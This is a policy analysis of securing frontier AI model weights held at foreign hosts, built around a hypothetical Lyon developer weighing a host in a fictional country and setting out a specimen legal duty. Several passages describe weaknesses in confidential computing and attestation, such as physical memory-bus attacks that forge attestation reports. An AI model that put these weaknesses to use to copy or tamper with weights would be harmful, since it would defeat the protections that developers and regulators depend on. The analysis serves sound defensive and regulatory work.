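Orvelle, a developer in Lyon, sells a model with systemic risk under the AI Act. The model has a trillion parameters, or individual weights, which is realistic because Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill two terabytes.

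Orvelle wants to rent from an independent host in Sorvania, a country about which the EU has made no finding. Sorvanian law lets the intelligence service order any company that operates computing facilities to provide access and technical help. No court has to approve the order, and a company that tells its customer commits a crime. Orvelle is considering three uses:

- Storage: the host keeps an encrypted backup of the weights, and the keys stay in Lyon.
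- Serving: the model answers users' requests on 500 servers with confidential computing, which Orvelle checks by attestation.
- Training: Orvelle trains its next model on 20,000 chips, and the host's administrators control the machines.

### Steps 1 to 3: the copies, the contract and the country

In step 1, Orvelle lists every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach it. Storage involves one file, serving puts a complete copy on each group of machines that answers requests, and training saves another copy every few hours. The list also includes a support contractor that logs in to the host's network from another country.

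Orvelle's evidence is the contract, the serial numbers of its machines, the host's list of companies with access, and timed signals that show the chips are within a certain distance. It needs the timed signals because standard attestation does not show where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. A regulator would reject a list that gave the building's address but left out a contractor with access. TikTok made a similar mistake when it relied on the location of its servers.

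The EDPB also tells exporters to send only the data they need. Orvelle could apply this by serving a smaller, less capable model from Sorvania and keeping its best one in Europe.

Step 2 is to identify the legal basis for the transfer. No standard contract exists for model weights, so Orvelle copies the useful parts of the standard contract for personal data: the right to audit, the duty to report government demands, and the duty to return or destroy copies. It also needs proof that the host's subcontractors have accepted the same terms. A regulator would reject a contract under which the host's general terms override these promises. If Orvelle serves European users from Sorvania, it will also need an ordinary transfer impact assessment, because users' questions will often contain personal data.

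Step 3 is harder to adapt. The EDPB asks whether a state's powers go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A narrow, court-approved warrant would meet that test and could still give a government the weights of a dangerous model. But a rule against any host state that could obtain the weights would exclude every country, including France. A workable test is whether the weights would have protection essentially equivalent to that at a site in the developer's own country.

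Orvelle writes down what Sorvania's intelligence service is legally allowed to do, what it technically can do, and whether Orvelle would find out. It supports this part of the file with the law, a local lawyer's opinion and reports by oversight bodies. Exporters of personal data can sometimes cite other companies' experience, but no developer has kept a leading model in Sorvania before, so Orvelle must assume that the law applies.

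The developer also records which attackers it expects. RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for this purpose in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 against a state that treats the developer as a priority target. A regulator would reject a file that described the intelligence service's powers but listed only criminals as attackers.

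### Step 4 for storage

Orvelle encrypts the weights in Lyon before it sends them, and the keys never leave Lyon. The host cannot read the weights, so an order from the intelligence service would produce only encrypted data. This arrangement matches the encrypted backups that the EDPB accepts.

The file names the encryption method, includes a certificate for the software, and records who has used the keys. Orvelle also downloads the backup once a year and decrypts it in Lyon, which will reveal any changes if the encryption method is suitable. The host could still delete the backup, so Orvelle keeps another copy elsewhere.

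The most likely reason for rejection is where the keys are stored. Cloud companies offer to store customers' keys, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider that does so could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. They also advise against using one key for too many copies.

The encryption also has to last as long as the data needs protecting, which for a medical record may be a lifetime. The weights need secrecy only until a model that anyone can download is at least as capable, which may take a few years. Nobody can predict the date, so storage passes the assessment on the condition that Orvelle chooses encryption with a wide margin.

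### Step 4 for serving

Answering questions without decrypting the weights is possible, but far too slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that splits the computation between parties and takes about five minutes per token, or word fragment, with a seven-billion-parameter model. A 100-token reply would take more than eight hours, and Orvelle's model is over a hundred times larger than the one in that system.

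Orvelle instead relies on confidential computing, which the EDPB's guidance does not rule out. Whether this keeps the weights from the host depends on who has physical access to the machines.

The file contains an attestation report for every server and a record of each time Orvelle's key server in Lyon released a key. Each report must name the generation of chip. According to Chrapek and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its memory or the links between chips, but the next generation encrypts both. A regulator should therefore reject a file that shows only that confidential computing was on. It should also check that the key server refuses to release keys to old software with known flaws, because an attacker could otherwise start an outdated version and use it to obtain the weights.

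Physical access is a more serious problem. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for an attack researchers demonstrated that year. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) disagreed with AMD and Intel (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, because physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to stop. SecurityWeek reported the researchers' claim that their attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, so the signed reports in Orvelle's file could be false. Allen and colleagues conclude that customers must assess the place where the hardware runs separately from the attestation.

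The result depends on the building and the expected attacker:

| Who can reach the machines | Criminals and dishonest employees | The host state's intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| The host's technicians, unsupervised | Fail, because one technician may be enough | Fail |
| The host's technicians, always with Orvelle's guards | Pass, with sealed servers and regular inspections | Fail for dangerous models |

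Orvelle's guards could not lawfully keep the intelligence service out. They could switch off the servers and alert Lyon, but only if they noticed the officials entering. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels require protected hardware that withstands physical attack. AMD and Intel do not promise that their hardware does, so Orvelle could not use servers in Sorvania to serve a model that needed either level. An older model that is little better than free alternatives could pass the assessment.

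Attestation also depends on trusting the chipmaker. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the technology prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid attestations for a fake machine. Sorvania makes no chips, so the risk from its government is small. The risk would matter more for a European developer that counted the American government among its possible attackers, since Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American. Parts of Nvidia's system are also proprietary and undocumented, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), so neither Orvelle nor a regulator can fully check how it works.

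### Step 4 for training

The host's administrators control the operating system and the storage on all 20,000 chips. They can read the weights in memory, copy the saved versions and change the training data. Orvelle could encrypt the disks and the network, but the machines would hold the keys, and the EDPB does not accept that arrangement for personal data.

Orvelle's file would contain the host's certificates, the host's promises, and logs produced by the host's staff. All of these depend on a company that must obey secret orders. A regulator would not need to show that anyone had copied the weights. Training on this host would fail the assessment because Orvelle could not show that the safeguards would prevent copying.

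Orvelle could ask to control the machines itself and switch on confidential computing. Training would then raise the same question as serving, which is who can touch the hardware. But the protection slows training more than serving. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps using a compact number format took 24 percent longer even on a single server, about twice the slowdown they measured without that format.

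CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that Nvidia's rack-wide protection is meant to cover training data too. But Orvelle would need 278 racks of 72 chips, and the racks would constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid expect a new technical standard to let chips and network equipment exchange data directly inside the protected area, once hardware and software support it. That would remove much of the speed problem but not the problem of physical access.

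### Steps 5 and 6: formalities and reassessment

For step 5, Orvelle puts the encryption and inspection requirements in the contract and checks that Sorvania allows them. The EDPB notes that some countries do not permit imports of encrypted data. A regulator would reject any safeguard that was illegal where Orvelle planned to use it.

Step 6 requires Orvelle to keep the file up to date. Orvelle records each check with a date and a responsible person, and lists the events that would trigger a new assessment, such as a change in the host's ownership or a newly discovered flaw in the chips. It also has to monitor its own model, because a building that was secure enough might no longer be if an update made the model much better at hacking. A regulator would reject a reassessment that changed only the date.

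### How weights differ from personal data

A theft of weights is harder to remedy than an unlawful data transfer. A regulator that stops a flow of personal data protects the records not yet sent, but whoever has copied the weights has the whole model and, in RAND's words, "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Copying Orvelle's two terabytes over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes, so the EU's standard contract, which gives an importer up to a month to correct a breach, allows far too much time.

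A state may also want the weights themselves, for its own companies or armed forces. An assessment under European data law covers whether government access follows clear rules and whether people can go to court. Those protections do little against an intelligence service that wants to steal a model and conceal the theft.

Data transfer rules mostly address who can read data, but someone who controls the machines a model runs on can also change how it behaves or switch off its monitoring. Even good attestation would not prevent the host from cutting off a job. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting the properties of large models, does not cover such interruptions.

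The Meta, Uber and Google Analytics cases all began with complaints on behalf of people whose data had gone abroad. Model weights would have no equivalent of Max Schrems to complain, because they do not belong to the public and anyone harmed by a stolen model would probably never learn where the thief got it. A regulator would have to begin most cases itself, so it would need to receive the assessments automatically.

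Other differences make weights easier to supervise. Hundreds of thousands of European companies may send personal data abroad, but only a few developers train models with systemic risk. If 15 developers each used ten foreign sites, a regulator would receive 150 files and could read all of them.

Weights are also easier to count than personal data, which spreads through emails, customer databases and support tickets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate as a single digital object, with research methods, which staff could pass on in a brief conversation. A developer can list every authorised copy of its weights and investigate any others. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected developers to end this.

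Large developers also have more influence over their hosts than most data exporters do, because a customer that rents a whole building can insist on inspections. A strict duty could leave smaller developers with fewer hosts to choose from.

### A specimen duty

The text below is a sketch of a rule for such cases. Its deadlines are suggestions.

1. Scope. The duty applies before a developer stores, runs or trains a model with systemic risk on machines that another company operates abroad, or that anyone abroad can administer. It ends when the public can download a model that is at least as capable.
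2. Assessment. The developer must assess in writing who can reach the machines, what the host state can do, and which attackers it expects. It must show that these attackers could not copy the weights, change the model or disable its monitoring.
3. Evidence for storage. The developer must prove that it alone holds the keys and that it has restored a backup within the past year.
4. Evidence for running or training a model. The developer must have attestation reports for every machine, logs that the host cannot edit, and an inspection within the past six months by people it chose. If it expects a state to attack, it must also show that the hardware would withstand physical access. The host's own statements count only if other evidence supports them.
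5. Filing. The developer must send the assessment to the regulator before the first copy leaves.
6. Reassessment. The developer must reassess every six months, and within ten days of a relevant change in the law, the host, the hardware or the model.
7. Withdrawal. If the evidence no longer supports the assessment, the developer must immediately stop sending weights and cancel the keys for stored copies and for machines that serve users. It must pause any training within 72 hours, and may resume at that host only with the regulator's permission.

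The filing requirement creates a security risk, because files listing the location and weaknesses of every leading model would be extremely valuable to a spy. The regulator would have to protect the files as carefully as developers protect their weights, or inspect the most sensitive parts at the developers' offices.

### Leaving a host during a training run

Stored weights are easy to withdraw. Orvelle destroys the key for the Sorvanian backup, and the file becomes useless unless someone later breaks the encryption. To stop serving the model there, Orvelle cancels the keys and sends users to other data centres, which may be slower or have too few chips.

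Training is much more expensive to move. Suppose Orvelle had gone ahead in Sorvania before the duty took effect. Its run needs 20,000 chips for 90 days at $3 per chip-hour, or about $130 million. On day 50 it reassesses the host and finds that it cannot stay. The remaining 40 days would have cost $58 million there. The only spare cluster it can find has 10,000 chips, costs $4.50 per chip-hour and will be ready in 30 days.

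| | Stay | Move, and continue from day 50 | Move, and go back to day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for chips | None | 30 days | 30 days |
| Remaining training | 40 days | 80 days | 140 days |
| Delay compared with staying | None | 70 days | 130 days |
| Cost of the new chips | None | $86 million | $151 million |

The table assumes that the smaller cluster works as efficiently as the larger one. Orvelle would also owe the old host $58 million for the chips it had abandoned, unless the contract released it.

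The last column applies if someone may have tampered with the model. Saved copies normally let a developer resume where it stopped, but Orvelle cannot trust a copy made after an intruder may have arrived. If the last clean copy is from day 20, Orvelle has to repeat 30 days of work. Orvelle needs that copy in Lyon, with a record of its hash, because the host could have altered any version it stored.

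Moving does not recover anything that the host or the intelligence service has already taken. The host can certify that it has deleted its copies, but Orvelle cannot check. Moving does prevent anyone in Sorvania from getting the finished model, but this benefit is much smaller on day 85, when the exposed copy is almost complete, than on day 10. A regulator might let the run finish that late under closer supervision, on condition that Orvelle does all later training and serving elsewhere. The regulator should make that decision, since a developer will always be tempted to argue that it has nearly finished.

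Pausing would cost Orvelle less than moving. Idle chips would cost it $1.44 million a day, or about $20 million for a two-week investigation. During the pause, Orvelle could erase the weights from the host's machines and later restart from its copy in Lyon.

Before signing the contract, Orvelle could make it easier to leave later. It could insist on a clause that ends its payments if the host can no longer meet the security terms, which would also give the host a reason to resist bad practices. It could test its training software on a second provider's machines. It could also plan to reassign chips that it uses for experiments or serving customers, although those customers would then get slower service.

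These preparations will matter more as training becomes more expensive. VentureBeat cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, if a training run cost Orvelle $130 million now, its successor in two years would cost about $750 million. Few hosts would have enough spare chips to take over that run halfway through.

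## Dividing the duty between developers, hosts and states

In the Sorvanian example, a European regulator can fine Orvelle if the host leaves its server cages unlocked, but the host pays nothing and keeps its rent. A duty on developers alone therefore improves a foreign host's safety controls only if developers pass the pressure on to hosts, either by moving to better ones or by paying their current ones to improve.

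### Whether the fine is large enough

A developer that cares only about money will choose the safer host if p × F > S, where p is the probability that a regulator discovers the breach and fines the developer, F is the fine, and S is what the developer saves by using the weaker host.

Under the AI Act, F is at most 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose Orvelle has a turnover of €2 billion and would save €6 million by choosing a host that refuses inspections over one that allows them. The largest possible fine is €60 million, so it deters Orvelle only if the chance of paying it is above 10 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other invented cases.

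| Developer's turnover | Maximum fine | Saving from the weaker host | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | €2 million in rent | 13% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €6 million in rent | 10% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €150 million, by starting three months sooner | No chance is high enough |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €150 million, by starting three months sooner | 17% |

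Starting sooner can be worth more than any fine Orvelle could face. The €150 million figure is invented, but in the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs roughly $178 million for a single 100-megawatt site.

The chance of a fine is probably far below 10 percent. The AI Office has only a small evaluation unit, and its officials cannot enter a data centre. If they examined three of 150 foreign sites a year closely enough to notice a problem, the chance of a fine would be 2 percent. Deterring Orvelle would then require a fine of €300 million, five times the legal maximum. The Commission would also have to show that Orvelle had been negligent.

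The formula leaves out Orvelle's interest in keeping its model. Suppose a theft would cost it €500 million in lost sales, and the safer host cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth €5 million a year to Orvelle, so the fine only has to make up the remaining €1 million. A 2 percent chance of a €60 million fine has an expected cost of €1.2 million, which is just enough. Fines can therefore influence a developer that is already close to choosing the safer host. But the calculation still leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, which a developer has no financial reason to count.

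Delay weakens the fine further. In the data transfer cases, investigations took about three years and an appeal could take four more. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a €60 million fine that Orvelle pays in seven years is worth €31 million today. A 2 percent chance of it is worth about €0.6 million, which is less than the €1 million gap. A young company that needs cash now might discount at 30 percent, which would cut the fine's present value to under €10 million.

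### Fines compared with orders to leave

An order to stop using a site can cost a developer more than a fine, and may also cost the host money. Orvelle, for example, spent $86 million on replacement chips and was delayed by 70 days when it left Sorvania in the middle of a training run.

The host's loss depends on the contract. If Orvelle still owes $58 million for the chips it abandoned, the host loses nothing and can rent them to somebody else. If the contract releases Orvelle, the host loses the $58 million unless it finds a new tenant quickly, so a host that expected a 5 percent chance of such an order would have reason to spend up to $2.9 million on preventing it. Regulators who want their orders to influence hosts should therefore require contracts to include this release.

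A judge might be as reluctant to order a halt to an expensive training run as the Irish courts were to stop TikTok's transfers. Refusing permission before the developer moves in does the developer much less harm, because it has not yet bought chip time or come to depend on the building. This is a reason to make developers file their assessments in advance, even if the regulator can study only some of them.

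### Banks and their technology suppliers

In finance, the EU has put duties on both customers and suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Under Article 28, a bank that buys technology services from another company remains fully responsible for complying with financial law. It must keep a register of these contracts and be able to end one if, for example, the supplier turns out to manage security badly.

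Article 30 requires the contract to name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and requires the supplier to give notice before changing them. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator must have the right to inspect the supplier. Orvelle has to bargain for such terms, whereas a bank can tell its supplier that it cannot legally sign without them.

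DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the banks' registers to identify critical suppliers. They designated 19 between April and November 2025 and published the list on 18 November, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and the data centre operator Equinix, according to Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*. EU officials therefore already supervise some companies that host AI models, but only for their services to financial firms.

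A lead overseer, one of the three authorities, can demand documents, inspect suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It cannot fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of the service, so the direct supervision of suppliers still relies on pressure from their customers.

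Under DORA, a critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of its designation, or financial firms there may no longer use it. The subsidiary gives regulators a company they can question and penalise at home. They can still inspect sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authority does not object. Under a similar rule for AI, Humain might open a subsidiary in Dublin, but an inspector would need permission to see the servers at Neom.

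The first report on major technology incidents under DORA came out in June 2026. Financial firms reported 3,383 such incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). About 29 percent originated with third parties and about 10 percent involved cybersecurity, according to Chambers' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT related incidents under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* notes that the third parties include firms' own technology subsidiaries and other financial companies as well as outside suppliers. *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, a notice from the EU markets regulator ESMA, described the direct impact on clients as generally limited.

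These figures cannot show whether DORA works, because there is no earlier year to compare them with and the teams that examine the 19 suppliers were not in place until the end of 2025. They also mostly reflect breakdowns, which customers notice. Someone could copy a model's weights without causing an outage, so an AI regulator that counted incidents might detect very few thefts.

### Chips as leverage over hosts

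The United States can pressure foreign hosts directly because they want American chips. The Commerce Department's latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and deals with Chinese companies that go abroad to rent chips they could not buy. The department had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

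A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The data centre can be anywhere. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from deliberate ignorance. Exporters and data centres must also investigate their customers, including indirect owners.

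The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Suppose a host in Thailand rents 1,000 chips rated at 15,000 each to a company from Shenzhen. The total is 15 million, so the rule applies. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so splitting the job between two sites that worked as one would not avoid it.

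The host also needs a licence if it bought the chips for permitted customers and later rents them to restricted ones. Hosts that were already serving such customers when the department published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat could work even without a fine, because a host without new chips would gradually lose customers to better-equipped competitors. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

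The rule controls only who uses the chips, so a host could trace the ownership of every customer and still let an unsupervised technician copy an American developer's weights. The security requirements in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule went further, and some were due to apply from January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

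The Commerce Department could still attach such requirements to individual licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China, including security procedures at the recipient and checks on the recipient's customers. It could also require Gulf hosts to protect tenants' weights, because the November rule restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The department would have to check what hosts did with the chips after delivery, and it would have less leverage if hosts could buy comparable chips elsewhere.

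### Giving hosts duties of their own

The academic case for regulating hosts predates these rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that companies that rent out computing power should help governments regulate AI in four ways:

- Securers protect the models and equipment in their data centres.
- Record-keepers document which customers use how much computing power.
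- Verifiers check customers' identities and whether a job looks like a large training run.
- Enforcers refuse or cut off customers that break the rules.

Hosts already hold much of the information needed to identify large training runs, such as the number of chips a customer rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues therefore think hosts could identify these runs without reading customers' data. Only a few companies rent out computing power on this scale, which makes them easier to supervise than every user of AI.

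Protecting weights falls mainly under the host's role as securer. The host's other roles let a regulator check the tenant through the host, whereas a verification duty makes the tenant check the host. Using both approaches would give a regulator two accounts of the same computing job. If Orvelle reported 20,000 chips and its host reported 25,000, someone would have to explain the difference.

These roles can also conflict. Confidential computing protects weights from the host, but it also prevents the host from seeing the customer activity it is supposed to verify, although the host could still count chip-hours. A host with close ties to its government could also use its record-keeping duty to justify collecting information about foreign tenants.

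*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers models that are already serving users. Training customers are usually large and easy to identify, whereas a running model receives huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling this use, 15 of which rely on technology that major companies already sell or operate. None of the 20 was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself. Duties on hosts are therefore most useful when the host cooperates.

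Legal duties on hosts work only where a government has authority over the host. A European law could require Equinix to guard its server rooms in Frankfurt, but it could not easily make a Sorvanian company do the same unless that company wanted something from Europe. Heim and colleagues consider international coordination essential for this reason.

### What other security rules achieved

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health care, payment cards and government contractors. They found that companies that assessed their own compliance often broke the rules. The health department relied mostly on self-assessment in the early years of its rules on medical records. When it audited a sample of organisations, it found widespread violations,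 and many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found missing login protections and poor handling of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts.

Outside checks can also fail. Payment card companies rely on software that scans merchants' networks, but in tests, some scanners missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. A regulator that hired a similar service to check AI hosts would have to test the service too.

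Regulators' workload matters as well. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point. A programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. AI developers in a hurry would be tempted to do the same if a regulator took months to approve a host.

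The regulators studied used penalties sparingly and usually gave organisations time to fix problems. They could also withdraw something the company needed, such as a nuclear operator's licence or a cloud company's permission to serve federal agencies. The health department publishes a list of data breaches affecting more than 500 people, which critics call the "wall of shame". An AI regulator could similarly name hosts that had failed assessments by several developers. It would need solid evidence and would have to avoid describing weaknesses that a thief could exploit, but it would not need legal authority over the host.

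These lessons are limited because little data on security performance is public, so Mitch and colleagues could not determine which rules produced the best security. All the rules they studied also apply mainly to organisations inside the United States, where inspectors can usually enter the building.

### Objections to a duty on developers alone

American evidence supports the objection that developers would produce good files about hosts with poor controls. According to Mitch and colleagues, checklists made some organisations treat security as paperwork, while flexible standards let them spend too little unless a regulator reviewed their plans. A duty on hosts would have the same weakness, because hosts can also produce good files without good security. It would be better to require evidence that neither company can easily fake, such as reports signed by the chips and surprise inspections.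 The regulator could also choose some of the inspectors. Unlike the health department, it would have few enough files to read them all, though these checks would not reveal secret government orders.

Relocation is a stronger objection to rules on hosts than to rules on developers. Chinese companies avoided chip controls by renting in third countries, so the November rule is based on where the customer has its headquarters, not where the chips are. A duty tied to selling a model in the EU works similarly. Orvelle would still have the duty if it moved the weights from Lyon to a lenient country or moved its head office, and could escape it only by no longer selling in the EU.

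Companies may still look for gaps in the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms could obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models and add up to 17 percent to development costs. Because €400,000 is tiny next to a $130 million training run, paperwork alone gives a leading developer little reason to leave the jurisdiction, though a three-month wait for a better host gives it more.

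Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far and relied partly on examples from other industries. In one, Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax, then removed the rear seats so it counted as a light truck under environmental rules. An AI developer could buy the servers in a foreign data centre and call the site its own, but the specimen duty would still apply if anyone abroad could administer the machines. A more serious gap concerns models that a developer trains abroad and uses only internally. These may be its most valuable models, and it might never place them on the EU market.

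Smaller developers would bear a heavier burden. If inspections and legal opinions cost €3 million a year, they would take 0.01 percent of a €30 billion turnover but 1.5 percent of a €200 million one. Mitch and colleagues report that firms with fewer than 50 employees describe security rules as a major barrier to defence work. The AI Act's threshold spares most small AI companies, because few can afford the computing power to train a model that meets it. Those that do could share inspectors, much as DORA lets several banks take part in a joint simulated attack on a supplier, and a government could pay for legal opinions on host states. But the government should not lower the standard for a dangerous model, because a thief gains just as much by stealing it from a small company.

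When chips are scarce, a host could also turn away a developer that demands inspections and rent to one that does not. This is a stronger objection to voluntary commitments than to a legal duty. If every developer that sells powerful models in the EU must demand the same access, a host gains nothing by refusing one of them. Mitch and colleagues similarly argue that common requirements reduce the competitive penalty for spending on security, as long as companies trust that their rivals face the same rules. The host could still prefer tenants outside the duty, such as its own government or a company that rents computing power only for weather forecasts. Regulators in several large markets would need similar rules to make that preference expensive.

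### Which regulator can reach which company

Nebius plans to rent a data centre from Humain in Saudi Arabia. If Orvelle rents some of that capacity to serve European customers, the EU can regulate Orvelle because it sells its model in the EU. The EU could also regulate Nebius directly, since Nebius is a Dutch company, and require it to tell tenants which building they are in and pass on their inspection rights.

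European regulators have less power over Humain than over Orvelle. They could order Orvelle to leave Humain's building, and could keep Humain's services out of the EU market if Humain sold any there. The American government has more leverage because Humain needs its permission to buy chips. A chip licence that required Humain to admit tenants' inspectors would do more than a European fine on Orvelle, but American officials would have to care about protecting a French company's model. They might care more if American developers used the same building.

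Nobody in this chain can give orders to the Saudi government. Other governments could negotiate inspections, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how states might check each other's large AI projects. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work could start with relatively little preparation. A state could probably evade monitoring devices attached to chips, and stronger protections built into the chips, until researchers had solved several technical problems. These checks are designed for agreements between states, so Saudi Arabia would first have to agree to them.

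Until it does, Orvelle may be the only company in the chain that a European regulator can both question and compel to move the weights. The regulator could act against Orvelle at once, whereas the model would stay in the building while it waited for Humain's cooperation or an agreement with Riyadh. Action against Orvelle would be more effective if Nebius had to give Orvelle accurate information and Humain risked losing its tenants or its chips.
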